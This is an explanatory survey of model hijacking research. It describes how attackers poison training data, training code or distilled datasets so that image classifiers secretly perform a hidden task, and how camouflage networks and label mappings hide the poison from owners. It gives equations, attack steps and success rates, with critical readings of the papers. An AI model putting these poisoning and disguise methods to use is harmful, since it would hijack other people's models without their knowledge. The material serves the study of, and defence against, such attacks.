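# Model hijacking: neural networks made to perform a hidden second task

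## What a hijacked model is

Model hijacking is an attack in which someone who can influence how a neural network learns makes it perform a second task, without its owner's knowledge, alongside the task the owner trained it for. *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2021) first described the attack, for networks that recognise images.

Suppose a company wants a program that sorts small colour photographs into ten kinds: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. An outsider supplies some of the training pictures. These look roughly like ordinary photographs, but each carries the features of a handwritten digit and is labelled using a private table that matches the ten names, in that order, to the digits 0 to 9. The company trains the program on everything it has collected, finds that it sorts fresh photographs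 about as well as expected, and puts it online. Other people can use it as an ordinary photo sorter, while the outsider can send in a disguised picture of a handwritten 7, get back the answer "horse", and use the table to translate "horse" to 7.

Salem and colleagues built such a program in a laboratory experiment that involved no real company or public service. The photographs came from CIFAR-10 and the digits from MNIST, standard research collections of 60,000 and 70,000 small images. Nearly all the evidence on model hijacking comes from laboratory experiments like this one.

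### Classifiers, labels and loss

A classifier is a program that puts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, whose names are called labels. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in the pixel values of a picture and outputs one number per label. These numbers add up to one and serve as probabilities, and the label with the highest probability is the answer.

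Nobody sets the weights by hand. The owner collects a training set, which is a large number of inputs, each with its correct label, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's answers fit those labels. To do this the algorithm needs a measure of how wrong the network is on a given example, and that measure is the loss. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the network gives "horse" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a horse, the loss is about 0.1; if it gives "horse" only 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the aim of training as

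$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(x_i), z_i\right)$$

Here $F_\Theta$ is the network with weights $\Theta$, $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $S$ training inputs, $z_i$ is its label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The algorithm searches for the weights that minimize the total loss.

A disguised 7 labeled "horse" adds to the total loss in the same way as a photograph of a horse, and training reduces the loss on both. The attacker therefore doesn't have to tamper with the training algorithm, which runs as usual on data that includes some examples the owner would have thrown out had they known what the pictures were.

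### Hidden tasks and ordinary backdoors

The original task in this case is sorting photographs, which is the purpose for which the owner trains the model and offers it to others. The hidden task, which the papers mostly call the "hijacking task", is sorting digits. A model that performs both tasks is a hijacked model.

The outsider's method was data poisoning, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Some authors use the term only for attempts to ruin a model's accuracy, which a hijacker wants to preserve, but NIST's broader definition includes hijacking too.

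Before anyone wrote about model hijacking, people had used poisoned data to plant secret behaviour in networks, usually a backdoor. Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of US street signs to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it had a particular sticker on it. The sticker is the trigger, the input feature that switches on the planted behaviour. Accuracy on signs without a sticker dropped by less than 1%, so routine testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

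An ordinary backdoor gives one fixed wrong label to every image that carries the trigger, whatever else the image shows. A hidden task has right and wrong answers of its own, so the label varies with the content of the attacker's input: "horse" for a 7, "cat" for a 3. (Researchers disagree about whether "backdoor" ought to cover both.)

### Where an attacker can get in

The outsider with the digits needed only the ability to add examples to someone else's training set. Many owners do take data from strangers. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, point to widely used datasets that volunteers contributed or that their makers gathered from the internet. But the hijacking experiments used many added examples. Salem and colleagues added 40,000 disguised digits in their main experiment, and although 10,000 worked equally well, that was still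 17% of the training set.

In a variant of contributing data, the attacker joins federated learning, where several parties train one model together by sharing weight updates but not their data. *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* (2024) extends model hijacking to this setting. Gao and colleagues note, for backdoors, that this setting helps an attacker because the server that combines the updates never sees the participants' data and so cannot check it for poisoned examples.

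An attacker can also publish a whole dataset. In *Osmosis Distillation*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) use distilled datasets, which are small synthetic collections that replace much larger ones to save training time. In their scenario, the attacker puts one on an open platform, and the victim uses it to fine-tune a network that somebody else has already trained on other data. The attacker knows neither the network's design nor the victim's training method. Shi and colleagues report that fifty images per class are enough. That is far fewer than the older attack's 10,000 digits, but the comparison slightly favors the newer attack because its victim fine-tunes only on the attacker's images.

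Training code is another way in. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, altered only the lines that compute the loss. Each time the altered code receives a batch of the owner's examples, it makes up further examples for the attacker's task, computes a second loss on those, and hands the rest of the program a weighted sum:

$$\ell = \alpha_0\,\ell_{m} + \alpha_1\,\ell_{m^*}$$

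The first term is the loss on the original task and the second is the loss on the attacker's task. The code computes the two coefficients during training, because the attacker who wrote it never sees the data or the finished network and so could not tune them in advance. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used this method to make a model that counts the faces in a photograph also covertly recognise particular people. They also found that the tests in three popular open-source repositories check the dimensions of the loss but not its value.

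The attacker may instead supply the model. Training is expensive, so many organisations pay another firm to do it or download a finished network and adapt it. According to Gu and colleagues, customers usually hold back some labelled examples and accept the network only if it reaches a target accuracy on them, but a network with a backdoor passes this test. *CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies both arrangements to hidden tasks. Its attacker runs all of the training and does not need to disguise the digits, because nobody else sees them. In the download case, the attacker still depends on a company adopting the model and letting outsiders query it. The attack also needs the network's raw output scores, which a service that returns only a label does not reveal.

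The last route is hijacking in a looser sense, because nobody changes the model. *SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) used networks that their owners had trained honestly, for instance to recognise emotions in faces. It compared the scores that a network returned for an unknown face with its scores for a set of known faces, and the closest match identified the person far more often than chance would.

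However the hidden task gets into the model, the attacker must later be able to send inputs and read the answers. NIST observes that backdoor attacks are unusual in requiring control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. A hijacker who works by poisoning the training data also needs control of both.

The routes also differ greatly in how much the attacker controls, which matters when interpreting results. Gao and colleagues note that backdoor attacks have a success rate close to 100% when the attacker runs the training, because the attacker can then train the model however they like. A high success rate in that setting is weak evidence about what an attacker who can only contribute pictures could do.

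### Four requirements

In the version of their paper that they presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in 2022, Salem and colleagues set four requirements for a successful attack:

1. The hijacked model performs the original task about as well as a clean model would, or better.
2. The attacker disguises the poisoned examples so that they resemble the owner's data.
3. The hijacked model gives the right answers to disguised inputs for the hidden task.
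4. Given the same inputs without the disguise, it answers more or less at random.

The fourth is the least obvious. It means that an owner who happens to try a few plain handwritten digits on the photo sorter will see only nonsense, and so will any other user. The disguise thus has to go on twice, once when the attacker poisons the training set and again at every query. (How the disguise works is the matter of the next section; an input that wears it is a camouflaged sample.)

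Salem and colleagues also tried a naive version of the attack, in which they mixed undisguised digits into the photographs. The resulting network scored the same on photographs as the one they had hijacked with disguised digits, and half a percentage point higher on the hidden task. Getting a network like this to do both tasks well is easy, because it has plenty of capacity. But anyone who looks through the naive version's training set will notice thousands of grey digits among the frogs and trucks.

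The requirements are designed for an attacker who contributes data. He et al. drop the second requirement, which is reasonable because their attacker keeps the hidden-task data private throughout. The first requirement doesn't specify how large a loss of accuracy still counts as "similar", so the reader, or in practice the model's owner, has to judge.

### Utility and attack success rate

Two measurements correspond to these requirements. Utility is the hijacked model's accuracy on the original task, compared with a clean model's. Attack success rate is the hijacked model's accuracy on the hidden task, after the attacker uses the private table, called the label mapping, to translate the model's output labels into hidden-task labels.

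In the photo sorter example, a clean network labels 897 of 1,000 new photographs correctly and the hijacked one labels 892, so hijacking lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. The attacker then sends 1,000 disguised digits, translates the answers, and finds that 990 are right, an attack success rate of 99%. Without the disguise, only about 100 of the same digits would be classified correctly, no better than random guessing among ten digits. Salem and colleagues measured these proportions.

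An owner cannot detect hijacking just by looking for the half-point drop in accuracy. Utility is measured against a clean twin of the model, and an owner who trained only once, on a poisoned set, has no clean twin. A hijacked model can also score higher than a clean one. When the original task was to sort celebrity portraits, the hijacked network scored 81.6%, 1.2 points above the clean network. Salem and colleagues attribute this to a regularising effect, in which the extra examples kept the network from fitting its own training set too closely.

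Classifying digits is about the easiest hidden task. When Salem and colleagues hid the portrait task inside the photo sorter, with eight classes based on heavy make-up, a slightly open mouth and a smile, the attack success rate was 73.7% and accuracy on photographs fell 3.8 points below the clean model's, to 85.9%. Halving the amount of poison raised accuracy to 86.7% but cut the success rate to 63.2%. Because a higher success rate can come with lower accuracy on the original task, the success rate means little without that accuracy. It also needs a baseline, since guessing uniformly at random among eight classes would be right 12.5% of the time, and always naming the most common class would do better because the portraits are unevenly spread across the classes.

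Attack success rate means something different for an ordinary backdoor. Gao and colleagues define it as the share of inputs with the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen class. A network can score 100% on that measure by detecting a sticker, whereas it has to tell ten digits apart to score 99% on hidden digits. The two measures that He and colleagues use compare the hijacked model with a benign one on each task, so their "exploitability ratio" of more than 85% on most datasets is not an accuracy of 85%.

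### The two claimed harms

Salem and colleagues give two reasons to worry about model hijacking. One is accountability, because a hijacked model could provide an illegal or unethical service under its owner's name, and the owner could be blamed. Their examples are a harmless image classifier hijacked to recognise faces in pornographic films, and one hijacked to sort people by sexuality from their facial features.

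The other is parasitic computing, which means using someone else's system to do one's own computation without the owner's knowledge. An attacker who hides a task in a free public model avoids the cost of training a model and, more importantly in their view, the continuing cost of running one. They cite Google's prices for hosting a model in Europe, which were between $0.11 and $2.44 an hour at the time.

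Later papers, including those by He and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, largely repeat both claims unchanged. *Vera Verto* (2024) ranks accountability as the main threat and updates the prices to between $0.992 and $2.48 an hour for one graphics processor. Ghorbel and colleagues add a case that reverses the first claim, in which the owner secretly misuses a model supplied by a reputable vendor. Both harms are so far arguments about what an attacker could do and why they might do it. The experiments with digits, photographs and portraits measured accuracy, not whether anyone would blame the owner or whether the attacker would save money.

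## Hiding the second task in the training data

Salem and colleagues tried a naive attack that put undisguised digits in the photo sorter's training set, but an owner who looked at the data would soon notice them. In the main experiment, the researchers added 40,000 digits to 50,000 photographs, so four in every nine files showed a grey numeral with a label like "horse" or "truck". Even with 10,000 digits, the smallest number they tried, an owner who opened 25 files at random would find at least one digit about 99 times in 100. The attacker therefore has to disguise the digits from people while keeping whatever a network needs to tell them apart.

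### The Camouflager

Salem and colleagues do this with a separate neural network, the Camouflager, which the attacker trains before touching the owner's data. It takes in two pictures and produces one. The first input, $x_h$, is a sample from the hidden task, such as a handwritten 7. The second, $x_o$, is a photograph of the kind the owner collects, from a stock that the paper calls the "hijackee" dataset. Each input goes through its own encoder, a network that condenses a picture into a shorter list of numbers. The Camouflager joins the two lists end to end, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture, the camouflaged sample $x_c$:

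$$x_c = \mathcal{E}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{E}_o(x_o)\,\|\,\mathcal{E}_h(x_h)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_o$ and $\mathcal{E}_h$ are the encoders, $\mathcal{E}^{-1}$ is the decoder, and $\|$ joins the lists. Both encoders and the decoder are small, with four layers each.

To train the Camouflager, the attacker needs a measure of how good a disguise is. The Chameleon attack, the simpler of the paper's two attacks, uses two losses that pull against each other. The visual loss compares the output with the photograph, pixel by pixel:

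$$\varphi_{vl} = \|x_c - x_o\|$$

The bars denote the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences. The semantic loss compares the output with the digit, but it works on features instead of pixels:

$$\varphi_{sl} = \|\mathcal{F}(x_c) - \mathcal{F}(x_h)\|$$

The function $\mathcal{F}$ computes an image's features, which are the numbers a late layer of a trained image network outputs. Images with similar content tend to have similar features. The attacker doesn't know which network the owner will train, so Salem and colleagues used the second-to-last layer of an off-the-shelf network, MobileNetV2.

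If the Camouflager returned the photograph unchanged, the visual loss would be zero and the semantic loss large, and the reverse would be true if it returned the bare digit. Training minimizes the unweighted sum of the two losses, so the Camouflager learns to produce a compromise image whose pixels are close to the photograph's and whose features are close to the digit's. Such images can exist because image networks respond to fine patterns that people barely notice.

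The compromise gets worse when the hidden task's pictures resemble the owner's. A face and a dog have more features in common than a 7 and a dog, so an output can score fairly well against the face while keeping much of the dog, and the owner's network then has less to go on when it tries to separate one kind of face from another. For this case Salem and colleagues devised the Adverse Chameleon attack. It adds an adverse semantic loss, $\varphi_{asl}$, which is the L1 distance between the output's features and the photograph's. The attacker wants that distance to be as large as possible and therefore subtracts it from the other two losses:

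$$\mathcal{L} = \varphi_{vl} + \varphi_{sl} - \varphi_{asl}$$

A single feature shows the effect of the minus sign. Suppose the feature has the value 2 in the photograph, 6 in the face and $c$ in the output. When $c$ is between 2 and 6, the semantic loss is $6-c$ and the subtracted term is $c-2$, so the difference is $8-2c$. This falls by two for every unit that $c$ moves toward the face's value, whereas the semantic loss alone would fall by one. Beyond 6, the difference stays at $-4$, so overshooting adds no penalty. The subtracted term therefore roughly doubles the weight of the hidden task relative to the photograph's appearance.

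### From the disguise to the query

The whole attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker collects samples for the hidden task and a stock of photographs, fixes the label mapping and picks a feature extractor.
2. The attacker trains the Camouflager. In every pass through the data, photographs and hidden-task samples form new random pairs, so that the Camouflager learns to disguise any sample in any photograph.
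3. The finished Camouflager processes a large batch of hidden-task samples. Each output gets the label that the mapping assigns to the hidden-task sample, whatever the photograph shows.
4. The attacker adds these pictures to the owner's training set, and the owner trains as usual.
5. To use the hijacked model, the attacker disguises a new sample with the same Camouflager, sends it in and translates the answer.

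The attacker doesn't need access to the owner's network and can reuse one Camouflager against several networks. Salem and colleagues trained Camouflagers for the photo sorter, then used them on a classifier for CIFAR-100, a related collection with a hundred classes. The attack success rate was 99.5% for digits and 76.3% for faces.

In the digit experiment, the Camouflager was trained on 10,000 digits and 1,000 photographs from the owner's dataset. Any pictures can serve as the disguise, but the main results are for the favourable case in which the attacker has a sample of the owner's data. A small sample may be enough. With faces as the hidden task, the success rate was 44.7% with ten photographs, 60.5% with a hundred, 73.7% with a thousand and 65.8% with ten thousand. The paper does not explain the final drop, which may just be variation between runs.

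### Digits, faces and objects

The owner's network in these tests was a ResNet18, a standard image classifier. The table gives the results for the four pairings of hidden and original tasks. The portrait tasks use the eight classes based on make-up, mouth and smile, and "objects" refers to the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

| Hidden task | Original task | Success rate without disguise | Success rate with disguise | Utility against a clean model |
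|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Objects | 99.5% | 99% | −0.5 points |
| Digits | Portraits | 99.7% | 99.5% | +1.2 points |
| Portraits | Objects | 80.0% | 73.7% | −3.8 points |
| Objects | Portraits | 86.8% | 56.8% or 58.6% | +3.8 points |

The first two rows use the Chameleon attack and the last two use the Adverse Chameleon attack. On portraits hidden in the object classifier, the Chameleon attack reached only 65.7%, and the Adverse Chameleon attack's extra loss term added eight points.

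The last row has two figures because the paper's introduction gives 58.6% for objects hidden in a portrait classifier where its results section has 56.8%, probably because two digits were transposed in one of them. The results paragraph also appears to swap the two pairings, giving 73.7% for hidden objects and the lower figure for hidden portraits. The introduction, the test of poisoning rates and the conclusion all give the reverse, and the scores without disguise support them. A clean network trained only on portraits scored 80.4%, and one trained only on objects scored 89.7%, so the undisguised score of 80.0% almost certainly belongs to hidden portraits and the 86.8% to hidden objects, as in the table.

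With the table's rows in the right order, disguising the data lowers accuracy by almost nothing for digits, about six points for portraits and nearly thirty for objects. The "above 99%" result is therefore for handwritten digits, which differ so much from photographs that their features survive almost any blending. The tasks that would worry an owner, such as recognising faces, are closer to those in the lower half of the table.

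The disguise also depends on the feature extractor. When Salem and colleagues replaced MobileNetV2 with MnasNet, another small image network, the success rate fell to 80.7% for digits and 60.5% for portraits. The choice of victim model mattered less, as the attacks stayed above 99% for digits and above 70% for portraits against two other standard architectures, GoogLeNet and VGG16. Undisguised inputs are supposed to get more or less random answers, and the hijacked object classifier scored under 20% on plain portraits, where uniform guessing would give 12.5%.

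### Would the disguise fool an owner?

Salem and colleagues tested the disguise by finding the original picture nearest to each of 1,000 camouflaged samples and averaging the distances. For digits in the object classifier, the average was 0.51, against 0.93 for undisguised digits. The paper describes this as about 82% less, but it is 45% less (0.93 is 82% larger than 0.51). They also plotted the samples in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together. The camouflaged samples were mixed in with the photographs, while the undisguised digits formed a separate group.

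Neither measurement involves a person looking at the pictures. Salem and colleagues describe their camouflaged samples as similar to the originals "with some added artifacts", and list those artifacts as a limitation. *Vera Verto*, a later paper by the same three researchers and a fourth, says more bluntly that the digits are visible in the earlier paper's photographs.

The labels could also reveal the attack. Photographs and digits are paired at random, so a camouflaged 7 may look like a frog, a truck or a cat, but its label is always "horse". With ten equally common labels, the label fits the visible object only about one time in ten. An owner who compared the pictures with their labels would find thousands of errors, though careless labelling would be a more natural explanation than an attack. The 1,000 photographs also have to cover 40,000 digits, so each appears about forty times, in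 slightly different versions and with different labels. A search for near-duplicates might catch these repeats.

### Text inside an image classifier

The Camouflager blends pictures with pictures, so the attacker can only hide tasks about images. *Vera Verto* (2024) shows how to hide a text task, such as judging whether a restaurant review is favourable, in an image classifier. It leaves the reverse, hiding an image task in a language model, to future work, because words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can.

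A network called the Blender takes the Camouflager's place. It first passes the sentence through BERT, a language model that turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers. A small network, the adapter, reshapes those numbers into something like an image. From there the design is familiar: one encoder for the adapted text, another for an ordinary "container" picture, and a decoder that produces the fused image,

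$$x_f = \mathcal{E}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{E}_1(\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{F}_{NLP}(x_h)))\,\|\,\mathcal{E}_2(x_c)\big)$$

where $x_h$ is now the sentence, $x_c$ the container picture, $\mathcal{F}_{NLP}$ is BERT and $\mathcal{A}$ is the adapter. The visual loss is the squared difference between the fused image and the container. The semantic loss is harder to define, since text features and image features have different sizes and meanings. The solution is to train an additional layer $\mathcal{F}_l$ that converts one into the size of the other:

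$$\mathcal{L}_s = \big\|\mathcal{F}_l(\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{F}_{NLP}(x_h))) - \mathcal{F}_{CV}(x_f)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_{CV}$ is an image network that extracts features from the fused picture. The attacker can discard both $\mathcal{F}_l$ and $\mathcal{F}_{CV}$ once the Blender is trained. A variant with a single shared encoder uses less computation and performed about as well.

The hidden tasks were to predict the star rating of Yelp reviews, from one to five, and to sort articles from the Chinese news site Sogou into five subjects. The hijacked models were classifiers for MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 objects and STL-10, a smaller collection of larger photographs. For each pairing of hidden task and classifier, the attacker fused 5,000 texts with 100 container pictures. The hijacked classifiers sorted 94%, 94% and 95% of news articles correctly, about one point below an ordinary text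 classifier trained on the full news dataset. They rated 65%, 68% and 65% of reviews correctly, one to four points below the equivalent text classifier for reviews. Accuracy on the original tasks dropped by less than two points.

An object classifier learned to rate reviews from 5,000 examples and came within a few points of a language model trained on 650,000. The attacker had already fine-tuned BERT on the hidden task before building the Blender, so the features added to each picture came from a network that could already predict the stars. Without this step the success rate fell sharply, and adding more poisoned pictures did not make up the difference. The attacker's BERT therefore seems to do much of the interpreting of the reviews, while the hijacked classifier learns to detect a signal that the Blender has put into the image.

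The pictures still don't match their labels. In one of the paper's examples, a one-star review of a dental office is hidden in photographs of a bird, a dog and a horse, all labeled "airplane". Since 5,000 texts share 100 containers, each container also recurs about fifty times. To address the mismatched labels, *Vera Verto* proposes choosing containers whose subject is hard to make out. The attacker trains a classifier, finds the pictures it misclassifies with the most confidence, and picks from those by hand. The paper shows examples of such pictures but doesn't report a success rate for an attack that uses them.

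### Poisoning the data for fine-tuning

In most of these experiments, the owner trains a network on their own large dataset. Fine-tuning an already trained network takes a much smaller dataset, so the same number of an attacker's poisoned pictures makes up a larger share of it.

Zhao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Without Payment*, target this setting with what they call a model parasitic attack, which has the same purpose as model hijacking. The attacker poisons the fine-tuning data so that the finished model performs an additional classification task while still doing its own, and then uses the victim's service for free. The attack's three named components are a "dual-cluster" strategy, a method for turning benign examples into poisoned ones, and a search for controlled perturbations (small changes to an input) guided by a "feature assignment loss". Judging by these names, the attacker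 starts from legitimate pictures and moves their features to chosen positions. Salem and colleagues' attacker instead starts from the hidden task's samples and disguises them.

### Osmosis Distillation

Shi and colleagues also target fine-tuning, but their attacker supplies the entire dataset in distilled form. Distilled images often look odd anyway, which presumably helps the attacker hide the second task.

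The attack has two stages, and the first is close to the Chameleon attack. A network called the Transporter, again with two encoders and a decoder, blends an original picture with a hidden-task sample. It uses the same visual and semantic losses but gives each an adjustable weight, so the attacker can favour one task over the other. Shi and colleagues call the blended samples osmosis samples.

The second stage shrinks the set. The attacker cuts every osmosis sample into patches and gives each patch a realism score,

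$$S = -\ell\big(\phi_{o}(x_c), \phi_h(x_c)\big) - \ell\big(\phi_{o}(x_c), y\big)$$

where $\ell$ is a loss, $\phi_{o}$ is a trained network that acts as an observer, $\phi_h$ stands for the judgment of a human observer and $y$ is the label. The human is notional: Shi and colleagues assume that a person would give a patch the same class as the whole picture. A patch scores highly if the observer network agrees both with that judgment and with the label. The best patches for each class go together in fours, like panes in a window, to make new pictures. Four worked best in their tests, since one patch carried too little information and larger numbers broke the picture into fragments. Each new picture then gets a soft label, which spreads probability over the classes instead of naming just one.

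Finally, the attacker adjusts the small set so that training on it has the same effect as training on the full set of osmosis samples. The method, trajectory matching, compares the weights that a network passes through in the two cases:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trajectory}} = \frac{\big\|\hat{\theta}_{t+i} - \theta^*_{t+g}\big\|_2^2}{\big\|\theta^*_t - \theta^*_{t+g}\big\|_2^2}$$

Here $\theta^*_t$ and $\theta^*_{t+g}$ are the weights at an earlier and a later point of training on the full set, and $\hat{\theta}_{t+i}$ are the weights after $i$ steps on the small set. The numerator is the remaining gap between the two networks, and the denominator is how far the full-set network moved. When Shi and colleagues left this step out, the attack success rate was much lower.

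The resulting set has fifty images per class, or 500 for a ten-class task and 5,000 for a hundred-class one. When victims fine-tuned a ResNet18 or a VGG16 on it, success rates were above 96% on all the ten-class hidden tasks and above 64% on the hundred-class ones. With 25 images per class, the ten-class rate stayed above 84%, but utility declined. The attacker also has to choose a network whose training path the set imitates, but it didn't need to match the victim's network. A set built around ResNet18 gave 97.9% on DenseNet-121 and 95.5% on MobileNetV3. With a different feature extractor, the hundred-class success rate dropped to about 60%.

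The hijacked models' accuracy on their original task looks less impressive. On CIFAR-10, the hijacked ResNet18 classified about 68% of photographs correctly, whereas Salem and colleagues' clean ResNet18, trained on all 50,000 real photographs, reached 89.7%. Shi and colleagues report that their hijacked models come within 1.52 points of a clean one, but that clean model was also trained on a distilled set, with fifty images per class. The attack therefore adds little to the loss of accuracy that an owner has already accepted by using distilled data, and an owner who needs 90% accuracy would not use this dataset.

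#### One set of pictures, two tasks

In the Chameleon attacks and *Vera Verto*, the network learns its original task, sorting objects, from the owner's photographs and the hidden task from examples the attacker adds. In Osmosis Distillation there are no owner's photographs, so the network has to learn both tasks from the same few hundred pictures. The paper does not make clear how this works.

The difficulty is the label. Suppose the label mapping matches "horse" with the digit 7. One of the paper's algorithms pairs pictures by that mapping, so a 7 always goes into a horse, and "horse" is the correct answer for both tasks. A network could then learn to respond to either the horse or the 7. But the description of the experiments refers to "random pairing of original and hijacking samples". If that means that a 7 may go into a frog, then the label can be right for the 7 or for the frog but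 not for both, and it's hard to see how the network would learn to recognise frogs. (A soft label could in principle split its probability between the two answers, but Shi and colleagues do not describe theirs that way.)

Matched pairing would complicate testing. If the test digits were also hidden in matching photographs, the network could classify a 7 correctly just by recognising the horse. A real attacker couldn't choose a matching photograph without already knowing the digit. Shi and colleagues define the attack success rate as accuracy on the hidden task's test set, but do not state which photographs, if any, the test samples were hidden in.

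With CIFAR-10 as the hidden task inside a CIFAR-100 classifier, their success rate exceeded 97%. The same ten classes reached only about 68% as an original task, trained from a smaller distilled set, and 89.7% in Salem and colleagues' clean network. Disguise lowered the success rate in every one of Salem and colleagues' experiments, so a disguised hidden task that beats a clean, fully trained classifier on the same classes needs an explanation. Information about the answer may have leaked into the blended pictures, and the extra training images and the pretrained network may also explain some of the difference. Until someone separates these effects, the 96% and 97% figures are weaker evidence than they look.

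### How much poison a hidden task needs

The papers report the amount of poisoned data in different ways, so the table below gives it for the main results as the attacker's share of all training images.

| Attack | Clean pictures | Poisoned pictures | Attacker's share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salem and colleagues, digits in objects | 50,000 | 10,000 | 17% | 99% |
| Salem and colleagues, digits in objects | 50,000 | 40,000 | 44% | 99% |
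| Salem and colleagues, portraits in objects | 50,000 | 20,000 | 29% | 63.2% |
| Salem and colleagues, portraits in objects | 50,000 | 40,000 | 44% | 73.7% |
| *Vera Verto*, reviews in objects | 50,000 | 2,500 | 5% | under 60% |
| *Vera Verto*, reviews in objects | 50,000 | 5,000 | 9% | 68% |
| *Vera Verto*, news in MNIST digits | 60,000 | 5,000 | 8% | 94% |
| *Vera Verto*, news in STL-10 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 95% |
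| Shi and colleagues, digits in objects | none | 500 | 100% | above 96% |

(Salem and colleagues give the 29% as 28%. *Vera Verto* puts its own shares slightly lower, at 4.2% and 8.3%, because in that passage it counts 60,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures instead of the 50,000 that it reports using for training.)

These shares are large compared with the far smaller ones needed to cause a single wrong answer. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes such an attack on networks that learn mostly from unlabelled pictures. The attacker knew the weights from which training would resume, altered 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and made the network misclassify one chosen picture in 8 of 10 trials. A hijacker needs right answers on thousands of pictures the network has never processed, so it isn't surprising that they have to contribute something closer to a full training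 set for the hidden task.

That suggests the number of poisoned pictures may matter more than their share, and *Vera Verto* provides some evidence for this. On news articles, 5,000 fused pictures worked about equally well when they made up half of the training set and when they made up a thirteenth. If this held for much larger collections, the attacker would be much better off. The paper notes that poison could be a negligible fraction of ImageNet, which has more than 1.2 million pictures. There, 5,000 fused pictures would be about 0.4% of the collection, but the paper did not test this.

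Shi and colleagues found a contrary result when they mixed real pictures into their distilled set, as a cautious owner might, in proportions from 1% to 90%. The attack success rate declined only slightly up to 50% and dropped steeply beyond 70%. They don't define the proportion, but it is probably the real pictures' share of the mixture. If it were the share of CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs, the 50% setting would have added 25,000 of them to 500 distilled ones, which would surely have raised accuracy on the original task well above 68%. Accuracy barely changed between 1% and 50%. On that reading, somewhere above 1,200 real photographs is enough to start removing the hidden task from a ten-class model. They argue that owners who choose distilled data for speed would add only a little real data, which is plausible. The result also means that this attack, which uses the fewest samples, needs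 them to make up a larger share of the training set than other attacks do.

None of these experiments tested how large a share of the training data an outsider could actually supply. A contributor who supplies one in six of the pictures in a company's collection is an important supplier, and somebody might well check their pictures and labels. But in a small fine-tuning set, the same share could be a few hundred files. The lowest share in any of the main results is about 8%, with news articles that a fine-tuned language model had already processed. For hidden faces, which Salem and colleagues use to explain why hijacking matters, the lowest share they report is 29%, and at that level the model gets more than a third of the answers wrong.

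## Reading hidden answers from ordinary outputs

Once the poisoning has worked, the attacker still needs a way to read the hidden task's answers. The photo sorter has ten possible outputs, from "airplane" to "truck", and none is a digit. The owner chose the labels, so an attacker who only contributes training data can't add another. The model therefore has to give the hidden task's answers as ordinary labels, in a code that only the attacker knows.

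### The label mapping

That code is the label mapping. Salem and colleagues made theirs in the simplest way, by numbering the labels of both tasks and pairing those with the same number, whatever they mean:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | airplane | automobile | bird | cat | deer | dog | frog | horse | ship | truck |

The attacker uses the table to label a camouflaged 7 "horse" for training, and uses it in reverse to turn the model's answer "horse" back into 7. If the model returns "truck" for a camouflaged 7, the attacker decodes it as 9 and cannot tell from the label that the answer is wrong.

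The attacker can match the ten digits with the ten labels in any of 3,628,800 ways, but must use the same pairing throughout. Anyone who knew which digits were hidden in a few dozen of the attacker's pictures could work out the pairing from the model's answers. The disguise described in the previous section protects the attacker more than a secret pairing does, because an owner who reads the query log finds only photographs that the model seems to have mislabelled.

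### One label, 3.3 bits

The attacker learns only which of ten labels the photo sorter chose. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among $n$ labels carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so each of the photo sorter's labels carries at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits.

Suppose the hidden task is to recognise a hundred people, all equally common. Naming one of them takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, which is more than one label can carry. In general, $q$ queries to a model with $n$ labels can produce at most $n^q$ different sequences of answers, and the attacker needs at least one sequence for each of the $m$ hidden classes:

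$$n^q \ge m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \ge \frac{\log m}{\log n}$$

With ten labels and a hundred people, $q$ is at least 2. The first label could give the tens digit of a person's number and the second the units digit. An attacker who makes only one query can name only ten of the hundred people, so the success rate can't exceed 10%, however well the network has learned the faces.

Salem and colleagues state that the hidden task in their attack can't have more classes than the original task. *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* describes this limit as common to all existing hijacking studies. Its own limit is slightly tighter because it reserves one of the ten labels for another purpose, leaving nine for the hidden task.

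One of Salem and colleagues' results seems to exceed the limit. They trained a portrait classifier with eight classes to secretly recognize ten digits, and reported a success rate of 99.5%. Eight labels can name only eight digits, which would cap the rate at about 80%. They don't explain the difference in their description of the experiment. They may have left out two of the digits, or the network may have had spare outputs that the portraits never used. In a real service, a spare output would produce a label the owner had never defined.

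### Querying twice

Salem and colleagues also tried to get round the limit with a two-step, hierarchical attack. The attacker first sorts the hidden classes into groups and gives each group a different trigger, such as a coloured square in the corner of the picture. The attacker then makes two kinds of poisoned copy from each hidden-task sample. The first is camouflaged, has no trigger, and gets a label that stands for the sample's group. The second has the group's trigger and gets a label for the sample's class, which is the remainder when the class number is divided by the number of labels.

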